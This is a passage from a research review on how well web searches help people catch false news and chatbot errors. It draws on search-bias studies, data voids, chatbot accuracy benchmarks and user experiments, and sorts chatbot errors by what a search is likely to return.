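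People also searched more in some experiments than in others. In Zurich they spent 17 minutes on average and made about six queries. Participants in Study 5 made fewer than two per article on average, by Elsweiler and colleagues' count. Longer searches may give people a better chance of finding a correction, but none of these experiments randomly assigned how long people searched. Differences in the claims or the people could equally explain the results.

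The first Japanese experiment and Study 2 both had many false beliefs to correct, so a shortage of believers does not explain their conflicting results. About 38% of people in the Japanese experiment believed the rumour without looking it up, and about 32% in Study 2 believed the false article before searching. Searching reduced belief by about a third in Japan, whereas only 5.8% of the believers in Study 2 switched to "false or misleading". The questions exaggerate the contrast a little, because the Japanese participants had to choose between true and false while the Americans could also say that they could not determine the answer. But belief in the false articles rose overall in Study 2, so the difference in answer options cannot fully explain the conflict.

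## How queries and search results favour confirmation

The quickest way to write a search query for checking a claim is to borrow words from the claim. Someone checking the chatbot's answer that a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right in 2000 might type "internet access human right 2000". Pages about Estonia's law of 2000 match those words better than the pages that would expose the error, which are about the French ruling of 2009.

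### Testing a claim by looking for examples of it

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit the positive test strategy. A person who follows it tests an idea by looking at cases where the idea predicts a "yes". They illustrate it mainly with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. The experimenter has a secret rule about sets of three numbers and reveals that 2, 4, 6 fits it. Participants propose other sets, hear whether each one fits, and try to work out the rule. Many guess "numbers that increase by two", propose sets such as 6, 8, 10, and grow more confident with each "yes". The rule is "increasing numbers", so every set that fits their guess also fits the rule, and such tests can never prove them wrong. Proposing 2, 4, 7 would immediately show them their mistake, because their guess predicts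 a "no" and the experimenter would answer "yes".

Psychologists often call this confirmation bias, but Klayman and Ha argue that it is usually a good way to test an idea. Suppose that 10% of stars have planets and that an astronomer's theory also picks out 10% of stars. For every star that the theory wrongly includes, there must be one that it wrongly leaves out. The wrongly included stars are all on the astronomer's short list, while the others are scattered among the remaining 90%. Checking a star on the list is therefore nine times as likely to reveal an error as checking one off it. In general, if p is the share of cases with the property and the theory picks out the same share, then

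chance of an error in a positive test / chance of an error in a negative test = (1 − p) / p

Positive tests are better whenever p is below one half. They fail in Wason's puzzle because the participants' guess is narrower than the true rule.

The strategy relies on getting a "no" when the idea is wrong. Wason's experimenter answered every test truthfully, but a search engine only returns the pages that best match the query. A query built from a false claim will often bring up a page with the same mistake, or an accurate page about something similar, such as Estonia's law, and the searcher can easily take either one for a "yes".

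A later version of the puzzle suggests a remedy. Ryan Tweney and colleagues told participants that every set of numbers was either "DAX" or "MED". The DAX sets were the increasing ones, and the MED sets were all the others. Participants had to find both rules, and they looked for examples of each. They solved the puzzle far more often, even though they proposed fewer sets that they expected to fail. A searcher can likewise treat a rival answer as a separate claim and run a second search for it, such as "internet access human right 2009". This works only if the searcher has a rival answer in mind, so it helps to start with a neutral question.

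### The narrow search effect

People's existing beliefs can also slant their queries. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. In the narrow search effect, as they define it, people write queries that lean towards what they already believe, and search engines, which aim for relevance, return results that lean the same way.

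The researchers first asked 768 people for their beliefs on six topics and for a query they would use to learn more about one. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis judged which way each query leaned. Most queries were neutral, and the share that leaned ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of coronavirus. The lean correlated only weakly with people's beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation rose to 0.34 when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of this second group said they had written the query to confirm what they believed, so the slant was mostly unintentional.

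Leung and Urminsky tested how slanted queries affect beliefs by assigning the queries at random. In six experiments, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposing phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". On every topic, their beliefs afterwards differed in the direction of the phrase, by between 0.29 standard deviations (crime rates) and 1.39 (nuclear energy). On a seven-point scale of how healthy caffeine is, people who searched for its benefits averaged 5.06, those who searched for its risks 3.51, and those who searched for both 4.43. When the researchers showed 251 other people identical results under the different queries, their beliefs did not differ, so the wording of the query did not produce the difference by itself.

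The effect extended to behaviour. In a laboratory experiment, 346 Dutch students searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had searched for benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated drink, compared with 36% of those who had searched for risks.

However, the researchers wrote those opposing queries, and the queries people write themselves matter much less. In another study, 751 people rated caffeine before and after a search, using either their own query or a neutral one. Among those who used their own, each extra point in the rating before the search was associated with an extra 0.64 of a point after it, compared with 0.55 among those who used the neutral query. The direction of people's own queries accounted for only 0.045 of that 0.64, or about 7%, so most of the persistence of their beliefs must have had other causes.

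Caffeine has benefits and risks, so these studies could not score people's final beliefs as right or wrong. They show that queries steer beliefs, but not how many false claims people would catch with better queries. Leung and Urminsky add that broader results may not help with a simple factual question, such as when the Eiffel Tower opens. People ask chatbots many questions like this.

### Data voids

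A search can turn up a denial only if someone has published one, however good the query. Golebiewski and boyd (2018), in *Data Voids*, use that term for searches where the relevant material is scarce, absent or deeply problematic. One of their examples is Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of about 500 people. Bing and Google reported tens of thousands of results for the name, but the first page of results consisted mostly of automatically generated pages like those that exist for every American town. Anyone could have got a new web page into those results with little effort. A place on the first page matters because fewer than 3% of Bing queries lead anyone to the second.

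News events can suddenly lead many people to search for something that has little reliable coverage. When a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, in November 2017, many people searched for a name they had never heard. Before much reliable reporting existed, activists on Twitter and Reddit linked the town and the gunman to Antifa, the left-wing movement, and their claims soon affected the first page of results. A Newsweek headline attributed the claim to far-right media, but search pages cut off the attribution and showed only "'Antifa' Responsible for Sutherland Springs Murders…". Vice and the fact-checking site Snopes published denials later.

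Anyone who believes a claim can put it on the web, but a denial requires someone to come across the claim, think it worth answering, and publish a rebuttal in words that a searcher will use. If a chatbot has just made up a claim for a single user, nobody else has had any reason to deny it. A search will then usually find, at best, a page with the correct fact, which the user must compare with the chatbot's answer.

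False news stories often have plenty of support online because unreliable sites copy stories from one another and favour distinctive phrases. In the last of their five experiments, Aslett and colleagues found that about 9% of all queries were the headline or web address of the article being checked. For false articles, 77% of these queries returned at least one unreliable news site among the top ten results, compared with 21% of other queries. The article itself was often one of those results, but without it the figures were still 57% and 18%. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase reliable publishers rarely use when they write about famines. Unreliable sites appeared in the results for 63% of queries with the full phrase, but for none of those that contained "famine" without "engineered" before it.

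Unreliable sites in the results could even help searchers who recognised them as unreliable. At least one such site appeared for 38% of people checking a false article but only 15% of those checking a true one, a likelihood ratio of about 0.4 (0.15/0.38). Someone who gave an article a 50% chance of being true should therefore lower that to about 28% on seeing an unreliable site in the results, even if the site supports the article.

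Data voids of this kind seem to be rare. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, collected Google's results for 1.4 million queries that people had shared on social media. Their best model classed between 0.44% and 1.16% of the results pages as low-quality voids. But the model was designed to detect poor websites, so it could miss a results page of reputable sites that never address the claim.

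Google did little to warn people about the voids. In October 2023, its banner warning of unreliable results appeared on 301 of the queries, or about one in 4,700. By September 2024 the banner had disappeared, although the websites in the results were hardly any better. While Google still used it, the banner appeared and disappeared on the same query within hours. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that the results are sound.

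Unusual wording does not always lead to bad results, either. *Googling the Big Lie* (de León, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2024) used 360 automated browsers to search for news about the false claim that fraud had decided the 2020 American presidential election. The browsers ran 11 queries on three search engines from Ohio, California and the United Kingdom. Niche queries used by believers, such as "sharpie marker ballots Arizona", did not bring up more articles supporting the conspiracy theory. Most of those articles came from broad queries such as "voter fraud 2020", probably because the story was so prominent that journalists had responded to even its more obscure details.

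A slanted search can also catch an error when a clear refutation exists, as it did when Kobayashi and colleagues told people to look for agreeable information about the welfare rumour.

### How successful searches differed

Elsweiler and colleagues used the query logs from Aslett's last experiment to study how people who caught false articles had searched. They analysed 765 queries about misleading articles, all from people who reached a clear verdict. Of these, 411 came from people who went on to reject the article and 354 (46%) from people who went on to believe it. These figures count queries rather than people, so 46% is not the share of searchers who were fooled.

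| | Searches that caught the false article | Searches that confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| Queries per search session | 1.82 | 1.53 |
| Words per query | 6.1 | 6.7 |
| Average rating of the news sites returned | 87.3 | 82.9 |
| Overlap with the headline | Lower, and falling with each query | Higher, and steady |

The ratings come from NewsGuard, a company that scores news sites out of 100 and treats those below 60 as unreliable. Both averages are well above 60, and they differ by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in query length could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

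Elsweiler and colleagues conclude that how people search matters more than whether they search. The logs fit that conclusion, but the habits of successful searchers could result from their scepticism rather than cause their success. A reader who already doubts an article is more likely to keep searching and to describe it in different words, while a reader who is inclined to believe it may paste in the headline and stop at the first page that agrees. The analysis also leaves out true articles. Pasting in a true headline may be a good way to find other reports of the same event, so advice to avoid the article's words could make readers miss some correct confirmations.

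To compare search strategies without differences between people affecting the results, the researchers simulated searches with their language model. They varied how much of each of 17 false articles the model was given before it wrote a query. The news sites in the first set of results averaged 94.6 when the model was given only the headline, 95.3 with the headline and first paragraph, and 94.1 with the whole article. Only the last two figures differ significantly from each other. When the model was given the whole article, its queries tended to reuse more of the article's words.

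A difference of about one point in 100 is tiny, but the articles were old by then and nearly all the results came from reliable sites, so better queries could not have raised the ratings much. The simulation also measured only the quality of the sites, and a highly rated site may have nothing about the claim. The most practical finding is that ratings tended to rise from the first result to the tenth, so the best sources were often not at the top.

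### Which results people open

Even a neutral question can return mostly "yes" answers. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) asked 261 people to use a search engine to answer one of three medical questions. According to systematic reviews, melatonin helps with jet lag, but antioxidants do not help with female subfertility and traction does not help with low back pain. Some participants also saw an AI summary that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

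Around 40% of the snippets, the short extracts shown under each result, gave only the answer "yes", and about 19% gave only "no". Of the 166 first clicks after a query, 93 were on "yes" snippets and three were on "no" snippets, whereas people with no preference would have clicked on about two "yes" snippets for every "no" snippet. Position on the page may explain some of the difference, since people tend to click near the top.

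The final answers followed the same pattern. Participants were right 89% of the time about melatonin, where the correct answer was "yes", but only 42% about antioxidants and 33% about traction, where it was "no". Familiarity does not explain the gap, because participants said they knew more about traction than about melatonin. The AI summaries are unlikely to explain it either, because they were wrong on all three topics. However, three questions are too few to show that people generally do worse when the answer is "no", and the researchers did not record what participants believed before they searched.

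Skill seems to affect whether people look at opposing evidence. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* describes an experiment that primed some participants with a negative slant on a health topic before they searched. Primed participants with low online health literacy scores spent less time on the results than an unprimed group and opened fewer pages that conflicted with their beliefs. Those with high scores did the opposite. Neither primed group changed its beliefs much by the end.

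### When a search finds nothing

Finding no support for a claim is also evidence, but it is easy to overlook. Suppose that a user is 90% sure of a chatbot's answer, which means odds of 9 to 1. Suppose also that a search finds a supporting page for 70% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Bayes' rule gives:

| Result of the search | Likelihood ratio | Odds afterwards | Probability that the answer is right |
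|---|---|---|---|
| A supporting page | 0.70/0.20 = 3.5 | 31.5 to 1 | 97% |
| No supporting page | 0.30/0.80 = 0.375 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |

An empty search should lower the user's confidence by 13 points, almost twice as much as a supporting page should raise it. But the search will find a supporting page 65% of the time (0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 20%), so the rises and falls balance, and the user's average confidence after searching is still 90%.

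If a user counts supporting pages as evidence but ignores a search that finds none, their confidence in an answer either rises from 90% to 97% or stays at 90%. After one search, their confidence averages 94.5%, although only 90% of the answers are right.

The error from ignoring empty searches grows with each further search. If five searches on a false claim are independent, the chance that at least one finds support is 67%. If exactly one does, a user who ignores the four empty searches ends up 97% sure of the false claim, while a user who counts them falls to 38%. In practice, similar queries return many of the same pages, so four empty searches are weaker evidence than this. Even so, running more queries protects users only if they count the searches that find nothing.

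How much an empty search should lower confidence in a claim depends on how likely the search would be to find support if the claim were true. If a search would find support for an obscure claim 25% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false, finding none lowers confidence only from 90% to 89%. If those rates were 99% and 1%, finding none would lower confidence from 90% to 8%.

A published court decision is close to that second case, since a lawyer can look it up by its citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the lawyer Steven Schwartz relied on decisions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Judge Kevin Castel's order of June 2023, Schwartz searched for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and could not find it. He assumed that ChatGPT had found it somewhere and that it might be unpublished or difficult to access, and it did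 not occur to him that the program could have made it up. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the decisions after the airline's lawyers and the court questioned them.

Schwartz's explanation in effect raised the probability he assigned to a search missing a real decision. If he had put that probability at 50% instead of 1%, an empty search would have lowered his confidence from 90% to only 82%. Such an explanation is legitimate when there is evidence for it, but the citation for *Varghese* gave a volume and page number in the series that prints published decisions of federal appeals courts, so a real case should have been easy to find.

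### Changing how people search

Searching a second time did not help in the one small experiment that tested it. Leung and Urminsky had 130 people look up caffeine and asked half of them to run a second search. Their final beliefs matched their original ones at least as closely (correlation 0.73) as those of people who searched once (0.58). A second query can easily be biased the same way as the first. The sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

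Thinking about the opposite query beforehand worked better. Leung and Urminsky assigned 431 people to search for either caffeine's benefits or its risks. The two groups' beliefs then differed by 1.67 points on the seven-point scale, but by only 0.87 among people who had first considered how their beliefs might differ if they used the opposite query.

The search engine itself can also add results that show the other side. In a study of 193 people, Leung and Urminsky showed some participants ordinary Google results for their own query and showed others a list that alternated those results with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". The mixed list raised the average view of caffeine from 4.22 to 4.72, and people found it just as useful and relevant. This remedy requires no effort or skill from users, but search companies would have to offer it.

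Elsweiler and colleagues tested whether short tips next to the search results could improve people's queries. Each of the 200 participants saw one of four tips or no tip.

| Tip | Queries per person | Average rating of sites returned | Caught the false article |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.27 | 90.4 | 60% |
| Read the first paragraph before searching | 1.47 | 90.3 | 57% |
| Use your own words | 1.37 | 90.8 | 55% |
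| Run several queries | 1.42 | 91.3 | 51% |
| Read all the search results | 1.47 | 91.9 | 78% |

The tips had no significant effect on the quality of the sites, which was the outcome the researchers had planned to test. With only about 40 people per group, the best of four tips could easily reach a 78% catch rate by luck. The experiment also shows little about whether the habits work, because people barely adopted them. Those advised to run several queries averaged 1.42, so most must have stopped after one.

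Click restraint means reading the search results before opening any of them. It makes sense if the best sources are often lower down, as they were in the simulation, but reading snippets doesn't replace opening pages. In the experiment by Bink and colleagues, the 36% of participants who opened no results were right 40% of the time, compared with 62% for those who opened at least one. More careful people may also open more pages, so the difference doesn't prove that opening them helped.

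Lateral reading means leaving a page that seems to support a claim and searching for what others have written about its publisher before trusting the page. *Preparing College Students for a Digital Age* (Ziv and Bene, 2022) contrasts this with checklists that direct readers to features of the page itself, such as its design, references and "About" section. Publishers control those features and can easily make them look trustworthy. The Employment Policies Institute, for example, has a professional website that presents it as a research body, but the restaurant industry funds it and it argues against raising the minimum wage. In one study, 90% of students failed to identify who was behind it, although they could have found out with a quick search of its name. On similar tasks, professional fact-checkers opened new tabs almost at once and reached the right answers.

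Universities were slow to teach the method. Ziv and Bene looked at the advice that 50 leading American universities and colleges gave students in 2019 and 2020, and found that 48 offered checklists.

Heuer and Glassman (2024), in *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, cite a trial in high-school government classes across a school district, in which lessons in lateral reading significantly improved students' ability to judge the credibility of online content. That skill should help people discount unreliable sources that support a false claim, but it helps less when someone misreads a trustworthy page, as the hurried reader did with Estonia's law.

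A brief lesson during the search has been less successful. Bink and colleagues built a chatbot that coached people in lateral reading and click restraint without answering their medical question. Participants with the coach also saw the deliberately wrong AI summary, and 52% answered correctly, compared with 43% of those who saw the summary without the coach. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Among people with neither the coach nor the summary, 66% answered correctly. Nearly everyone who had the coach used it, for about three minutes on average, but only 42% went on to open a search result, compared with 64% of those who saw the summary without the coach. The time they spent on the lesson may have made them less willing to look at the evidence.

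## How chatbot errors differ from false headlines

Most of the evidence so far concerns claims that someone had already published, such as headlines, rumours and videos. A chatbot's wrong answer, by contrast, responds to a question the person asked, often on a subject they know little about, and comes in fluent prose from a program that is usually right. Some of these differences make chatbot errors harder to catch than false headlines, while others make them easier to catch.

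### Users tend to start from belief

The students who checked news items believed only 4% of the false ones before searching. Chatbot users are probably much more likely to believe a wrong answer before they check it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) had 304 Americans judge claims before and after reading a short AI answer about each one. On factual claims, the share of judgements that agreed with the AI rose from 63% to 80%. The AI was always right about these claims, so the experiment can't show how many people would have accepted a wrong answer. But nobody told the participants this, and people who know nothing about a subject have little reason to doubt a wrong answer if it reads like a correct one.

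The researchers also varied the detail and tone of the answers, for both factual claims and opinions. A sparse answer gave one fact and one source, while a detailed one gave at least two of each, plus statistics. The tone was unsure ("I'm not sure"), neutral or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). On a scale from 0 to 100, people moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points on average after unsure answers, 15.6 after neutral ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Detailed answers also made people more likely to change sides. Going by the researchers' model, extra detail multiplied the odds of a switch by about 2.4 when the tone was unsure. An emphatic tone did not make a switch more likely. The neutral tone, which moved people most, was also the language model's default, since it hedged only when the researchers asked it to.

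People with weak initial views shifted their views the most, and many people who consult a chatbot start with weak views. Participants in the study by Yazan and colleagues rated their familiarity with each topic at only about 2 on a seven-point scale.

Other experiments support this. Yazan and colleagues cite work by Anderl and colleagues (2024), who found that people consider information more credible, and are worse at noticing its inaccuracies, when it comes in a conversation rather than in static text such as a Wikipedia article. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites research in which people trusted answers with references, even fabricated or irrelevant ones. Their trust typically fell once they looked up the references and found them wrong.

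If a chatbot writes its wrong answers in the same tone as its right ones, with as many figures and references, then its style is no evidence of whether an answer is right (the likelihood ratio is 1). A reader who trusts the style anyway becomes more willing to believe the chatbot's answers, but no better at telling the right ones from the wrong ones.

Style may also affect which errors people notice. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and 68% of those who used chatbots said they had come across a hallucination. Of these, 58% said they recognized it by the poor quality of the content. Well-written errors are less likely to attract attention, and survey respondents can't report the ones they miss.

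Users who start out believing a chatbot's answers have more false beliefs for a search to correct, but they may also stop at the first page that agrees with an answer. Like the hypothetical believers described earlier, they could gain a lot from searching and still confirm more errors than they catch.

### Most answers are right

Half of the items in the student experiment were false, and Yazan and colleagues made their chatbot give wrong answers half the time. Chatbots with web search are wrong less often than that on most recent tests, although their error rates depend heavily on the questions.

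In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about the day's BBC news over two weeks in February 2026. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives scores for FACTS, a set of tests that includes one for models with a search tool. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* covers HalluHard, which has 950 opening questions on law, research, medicine and programming, each with two follow-ups. Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots for a nonprofit, using real voters' questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises NPR's report of the results.

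| Test, with web search | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Same-day BBC news, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Flash 4.4%, Grok 4 5.0%, Gemini 3 Pro 6.3%, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 9.6%, GPT-5 15.0%, GPT-4o mini 31.0% |
| FACTS, search part | Gemini 3 Pro 16.2%, GPT-5 22.3%, Claude 4.5 Opus 26.8% |
| HalluHard | Claude Opus 4.5 about 30%, GPT-5.2 Thinking 38.2% |
| Voting logistics, October 2026 | ChatGPT about 10%, Copilot about 25%, Claude about 33%, all seven chatbots 13.9% |

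The FACTS figures are 100 minus the published accuracy scores, so they may include refusals to answer. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the first three rows.

The BBC test made the chatbots' task easier by offering five possible answers. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by 11–13% for the best systems, leaving even those wrong on about one question in six. Errors in the voting test varied in seriousness, and only 5.9% of the answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports that major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases.

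None of these tests uses a random sample of what people ask chatbots. Researchers often look for difficult questions, so the error rate in everyday use may be closer to the low figures than to the high ones.

Older error rates are a poor guide to how often chatbots are wrong now. On earlier tests with recent news, the best systems got 20% to 30% of questions wrong. Yazan and colleagues had hoped to build their experiment from questions that chatbots had previously answered badly, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers wrote five of their six questions themselves. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports problems in nearly half of chatbots' answers about news, but that figure includes poor sourcing as well as factual errors.

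The base rate changes what a search check is worth. Suppose that users judged chatbot answers exactly as well as the students judged news after searching, accepting 88% of the right answers and catching 80% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, they would get these results:

| | If 50 answers are wrong | If 10 answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 40 | 8 |
| Wrong answers confirmed | 10 | 2 |
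| Right answers believed | 44 | 79 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 11 |

When fewer answers are wrong, users' confirmations become more trustworthy and their rejections less so. If half the answers are wrong, 40 of the users' 46 rejections are correct. If one in ten is wrong, only 8 of their 19 rejections are correct, and they judge 87 of 100 answers correctly, three fewer than someone who believes everything. However, about 98% of the answers they accept are right, compared with 90% before checking.

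### What users can look up

Readers who doubt a news story can look up its publisher, which is a useful clue because nearly all the false articles in the American experiments came from low-quality sites. A chatbot's name is a much weaker clue, because the same chatbot gives both right and wrong answers. Users can still investigate the pages it links to, but TechSpot notes that chatbots often provided links that did not match the sources they cited. The lack of a publisher therefore makes errors harder to catch, but it helps in one respect, because an error that a chatbot has just made up has no copies on unreliable sites for a search to find.

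Many chatbot errors are a single wrong date, name or figure in an otherwise correct paragraph. If the user searches for its general subject, the results will agree with almost all of the paragraph, and the user can easily take that as support for the error too. But a user who picks out the doubtful detail has an easier job than most people checking news, because a date or a figure, like the statistic in the Japanese rumour, is simpler to check than a misleading account of real events.

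The user's best advantage is the original question, which was written before the answer appeared and so does not contain words taken from the error. A search for "South American country second-highest plant biodiversity" favors neither Colombia nor Venezuela, unlike a search for "Venezuela plant biodiversity". Searching with the original question should make errors easier to catch, but does not guarantee it. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, the search button automatically looked up the question, yet people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate.

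The user's question may also contain a mistake. Suzgun and colleagues altered facts in their questions as a user with an imperfect memory might. The models' accuracy fell from 88–96% to 19–70%, and the most vulnerable model accepted the false premise 64% of the time. A user who searches for the same faulty question passes the mistake on to the search engine.

### Five kinds of error, sorted by what a search returns

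These differences are a reason to sort chatbot errors by the evidence a search is likely to find. The last column of the table is a prediction for an ordinary user who makes one or two searches.

| Kind of error | What a search is likely to return | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Copied from the web | Pages with the same mistake | Confirmed, unless correct pages are easier to find |
| Near miss | Accurate pages about something similar | Confirmed |
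| Invented detail or source | Nothing, or a page with a different detail | Caught, if the user takes silence seriously |
| Outdated fact | Old pages that agree and new ones that don't | Caught if the change was big news, otherwise confirmed |
| Misleading omission | Pages that support every sentence | Confirmed |

Wikipedia's article on "megadiverse countries" ranks Venezuela above Colombia for plant diversity, although the most recent figures from several sources put Colombia second to Brazil. Yazan and colleagues had their chatbot give "Venezuela" as its wrong answer, so a participant could have found the same answer on Wikipedia. But one inaccurate page evidently does not guarantee a false confirmation. This was one of the two questions that participants found easiest, perhaps because most other pages named Colombia.

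Copied errors are more dangerous when nobody has published a correction. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims circulating online. The chatbots repeated misinformation both before and after Full Fact wrote about the claims. A user who searched before the correction might have found little except the claim itself, while a later search could have turned up the correction even if the chatbot was still wrong. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Are Making Up US Election Races* (2026), some chatbots also repeated misinformation from AI-generated websites before the midterms. A voter who checked such an answer and landed on one of those sites would seem to have found independent confirmation.

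When a chatbot's answer is a near miss, the pages that seem to support it can be entirely accurate. Yazan and colleagues asked which global investment firm had committed a $5 billion fund to India in 2025, and the chatbot wrongly answered BlackRock. No firm had done so, but several companies had made similar investments in other years or of other sizes. A searcher will find well-known companies investing large sums in India, and has to notice that no single investment meets all the conditions. Participants did poorly on this question. The chatbot also wrongly named French Guiana as the country with the most forest per person. French Guiana does have the most, but it is a French territory, not a country.

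Near misses also turn up in practical advice. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT described travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, the group of European countries without border checks between them. Only people who travel on a visa are legally required to have insurance, and UK residents don't need a visa. A search for "Schengen travel insurance mandatory" will probably find many pages about the visa rule, and a British traveller could easily mistake them for confirmation.

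Some near misses are easier to catch. When the question was which single man-eating animal had killed the most people, the chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito. Participants did well on this question, probably because a mosquito is obviously neither a single animal nor a man-eater. The researchers chose all the wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results, so their experiment tests errors that the web appears to support and can't measure how common such errors are.

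Made-up items should be the easiest errors to catch when a complete list of the real ones exists. Tech Times UK describes a Washington Post investigation that found fictional election races in AI-written voter guides. Election officials publish the full list of races, so a race missing from it does not exist.

Wrong details about real things are often even easier to catch, because a search finds contradicting information instead of nothing. In the October voting test, Claude gave registration deadlines for a congressional district in Michigan that were later than the real ones. In Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*, AI tools got the annual allowance wrong for ISAs, which are British tax-free savings accounts. A voter could check the deadlines on the state's election website, and a saver could look up the allowance, so the main risk in cases like these is that the user never checks.

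A web search can expose an outdated answer or seem to confirm it. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current Pope after his death. Almost any search would expose that mistake, because news of his successor fills the results. "Suriname" was the correct answer to the question about forests during Yazan and colleagues' experiment, but sources soon began to rank Guyana first. Anyone who gets the old answer now can still find older pages that agree with it, and has no particular reason to check their dates.

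Changes in rules and entitlements probably fall between these extremes. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. An official website will usually have the new rule, but forums and old advice pages may keep the previous one for years.

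Full Fact also found misleading omissions in its test. Several models gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations, and Which? found the same problem, particularly with legal questions. Suppose a tenant in Scotland asks about deposits and gets a correct account of the rules in England. Looking up each sentence will lead to official pages that confirm it. The tenant will discover the problem only by searching for something the answer left out, such as "Scotland". A user who adds their own circumstances to the original question is much more likely to find the problem than one who checks the answer line by line.

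### What a chatbot's own search leaves behind

When chatbots search the web, they avoid many of the errors that a user could easily catch. The models that Suzgun and colleagues tested answered 51–61% of questions correctly without search and 89–97% with it. Over 70% of the errors that remained with search came from finding the wrong page or failing to find a relevant one. When the models found a correct source, they almost always took the right answer from it. A user who checks one of the remaining errors is often repeating a search that has already failed, possibly with the same terms and results.

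Web access therefore probably makes errors rarer and changes their mix. A model that answers from memory has to guess when it doesn't know something, and a search will often find no support for the guess. A model that searches and picks the wrong page produces an error based on an existing page. If so, a larger share of the remaining errors will be copies and near misses, the kinds that a search check tends to confirm. This is an inference from the causes of the errors, since Suzgun and colleagues did not test whether people could catch them.

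Users can still improve on the chatbot's search by checking different sources. All six models did worst on the Hindi questions, averaging 79% accuracy, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. For the Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet, and the English pages gave different details from the original reports. A Hindi speaker who reads the local coverage could catch an error that a second search in English would only confirm.

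## Experiments in which people checked chatbot answers

In several experiments, people could check a chatbot's answers on the web, and the results conflict. In one, searching made people trust right answers more and wrong answers less. In another, people who opened more web pages were no better at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. The kinds of wrong answers differed greatly between the two experiments.

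### Searches that usually found the right answer

In *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar et al., 2025), 560 people rated the accuracy of a language model's answers from 1 to 5. Some answers were genuine, and others contained a minor or major hallucination. One group saw only the answers, a second also saw a fixed set of search results, and a third ran its own searches.

| Answer | Average rating without search | Average rating with own search | Change |
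|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 4.16 | +0.18 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.42 | −0.24 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.63 | −0.38 |

The asymmetry from the news experiments did not appear. Searching moved all three ratings in the right direction, and it moved the ratings for the two kinds of error further than the ratings for genuine answers. It also did not make people more likely to believe answers in general, since the average of the ratings for genuine answers and minor errors was 3.82 without a search and 3.79 with one. The gap between those two ratings grew from 0.32 to 0.74, so people got better at telling genuine answers from minor errors.

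Ratings of answers with minor errors had the most room to improve, though. A perfect judge would have rated genuine answers 5 and, on a strict reading, wrong ones 1. Searching closed 18% of the gap to a perfect rating for genuine answers and 19% for answers with major errors, but only 9% for those with minor errors.

The average rating for minor errors also stayed above the midpoint of 3, at 3.42, which suggests that many searchers still believed them. The exact share depends on how the ratings were spread. If everyone had answered 4 or 2, 71% would have leaned towards believing the error, and if everyone had answered 5 or 1, 60% would have. Real ratings were surely more mixed, but searchers quite possibly confirmed more minor errors than they caught, even though searching reduced belief in them.

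People who ran their own searches were also more confident in their ratings overall. That confidence is useful when the rating is right, but average ratings don't capture the harm when someone searches, misses a minor error and becomes more confident in a wrong rating.

The fixed search results also lowered ratings of the wrong answers, but did not raise ratings of the genuine ones. Search results apparently reassured people about a good answer only when they had searched for themselves.

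Participants had an easier job than most people who check a chatbot. The researchers supplied the search query, so participants couldn't bias it by repeating words from the chatbot's error, and about 91% of the searches returned a correct answer. The experiment therefore mostly tests whether people use good evidence when they have it, and participants did to some extent. Minor errors were presumably harder to notice because the chatbot's answer looked much like the correct one.

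### Errors that the web seemed to support

Checking was harder in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, the source of several of the wrong answers discussed earlier. Each of the 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions. The chatbot's answer to each question was already on the page, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened Google's results for the question, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

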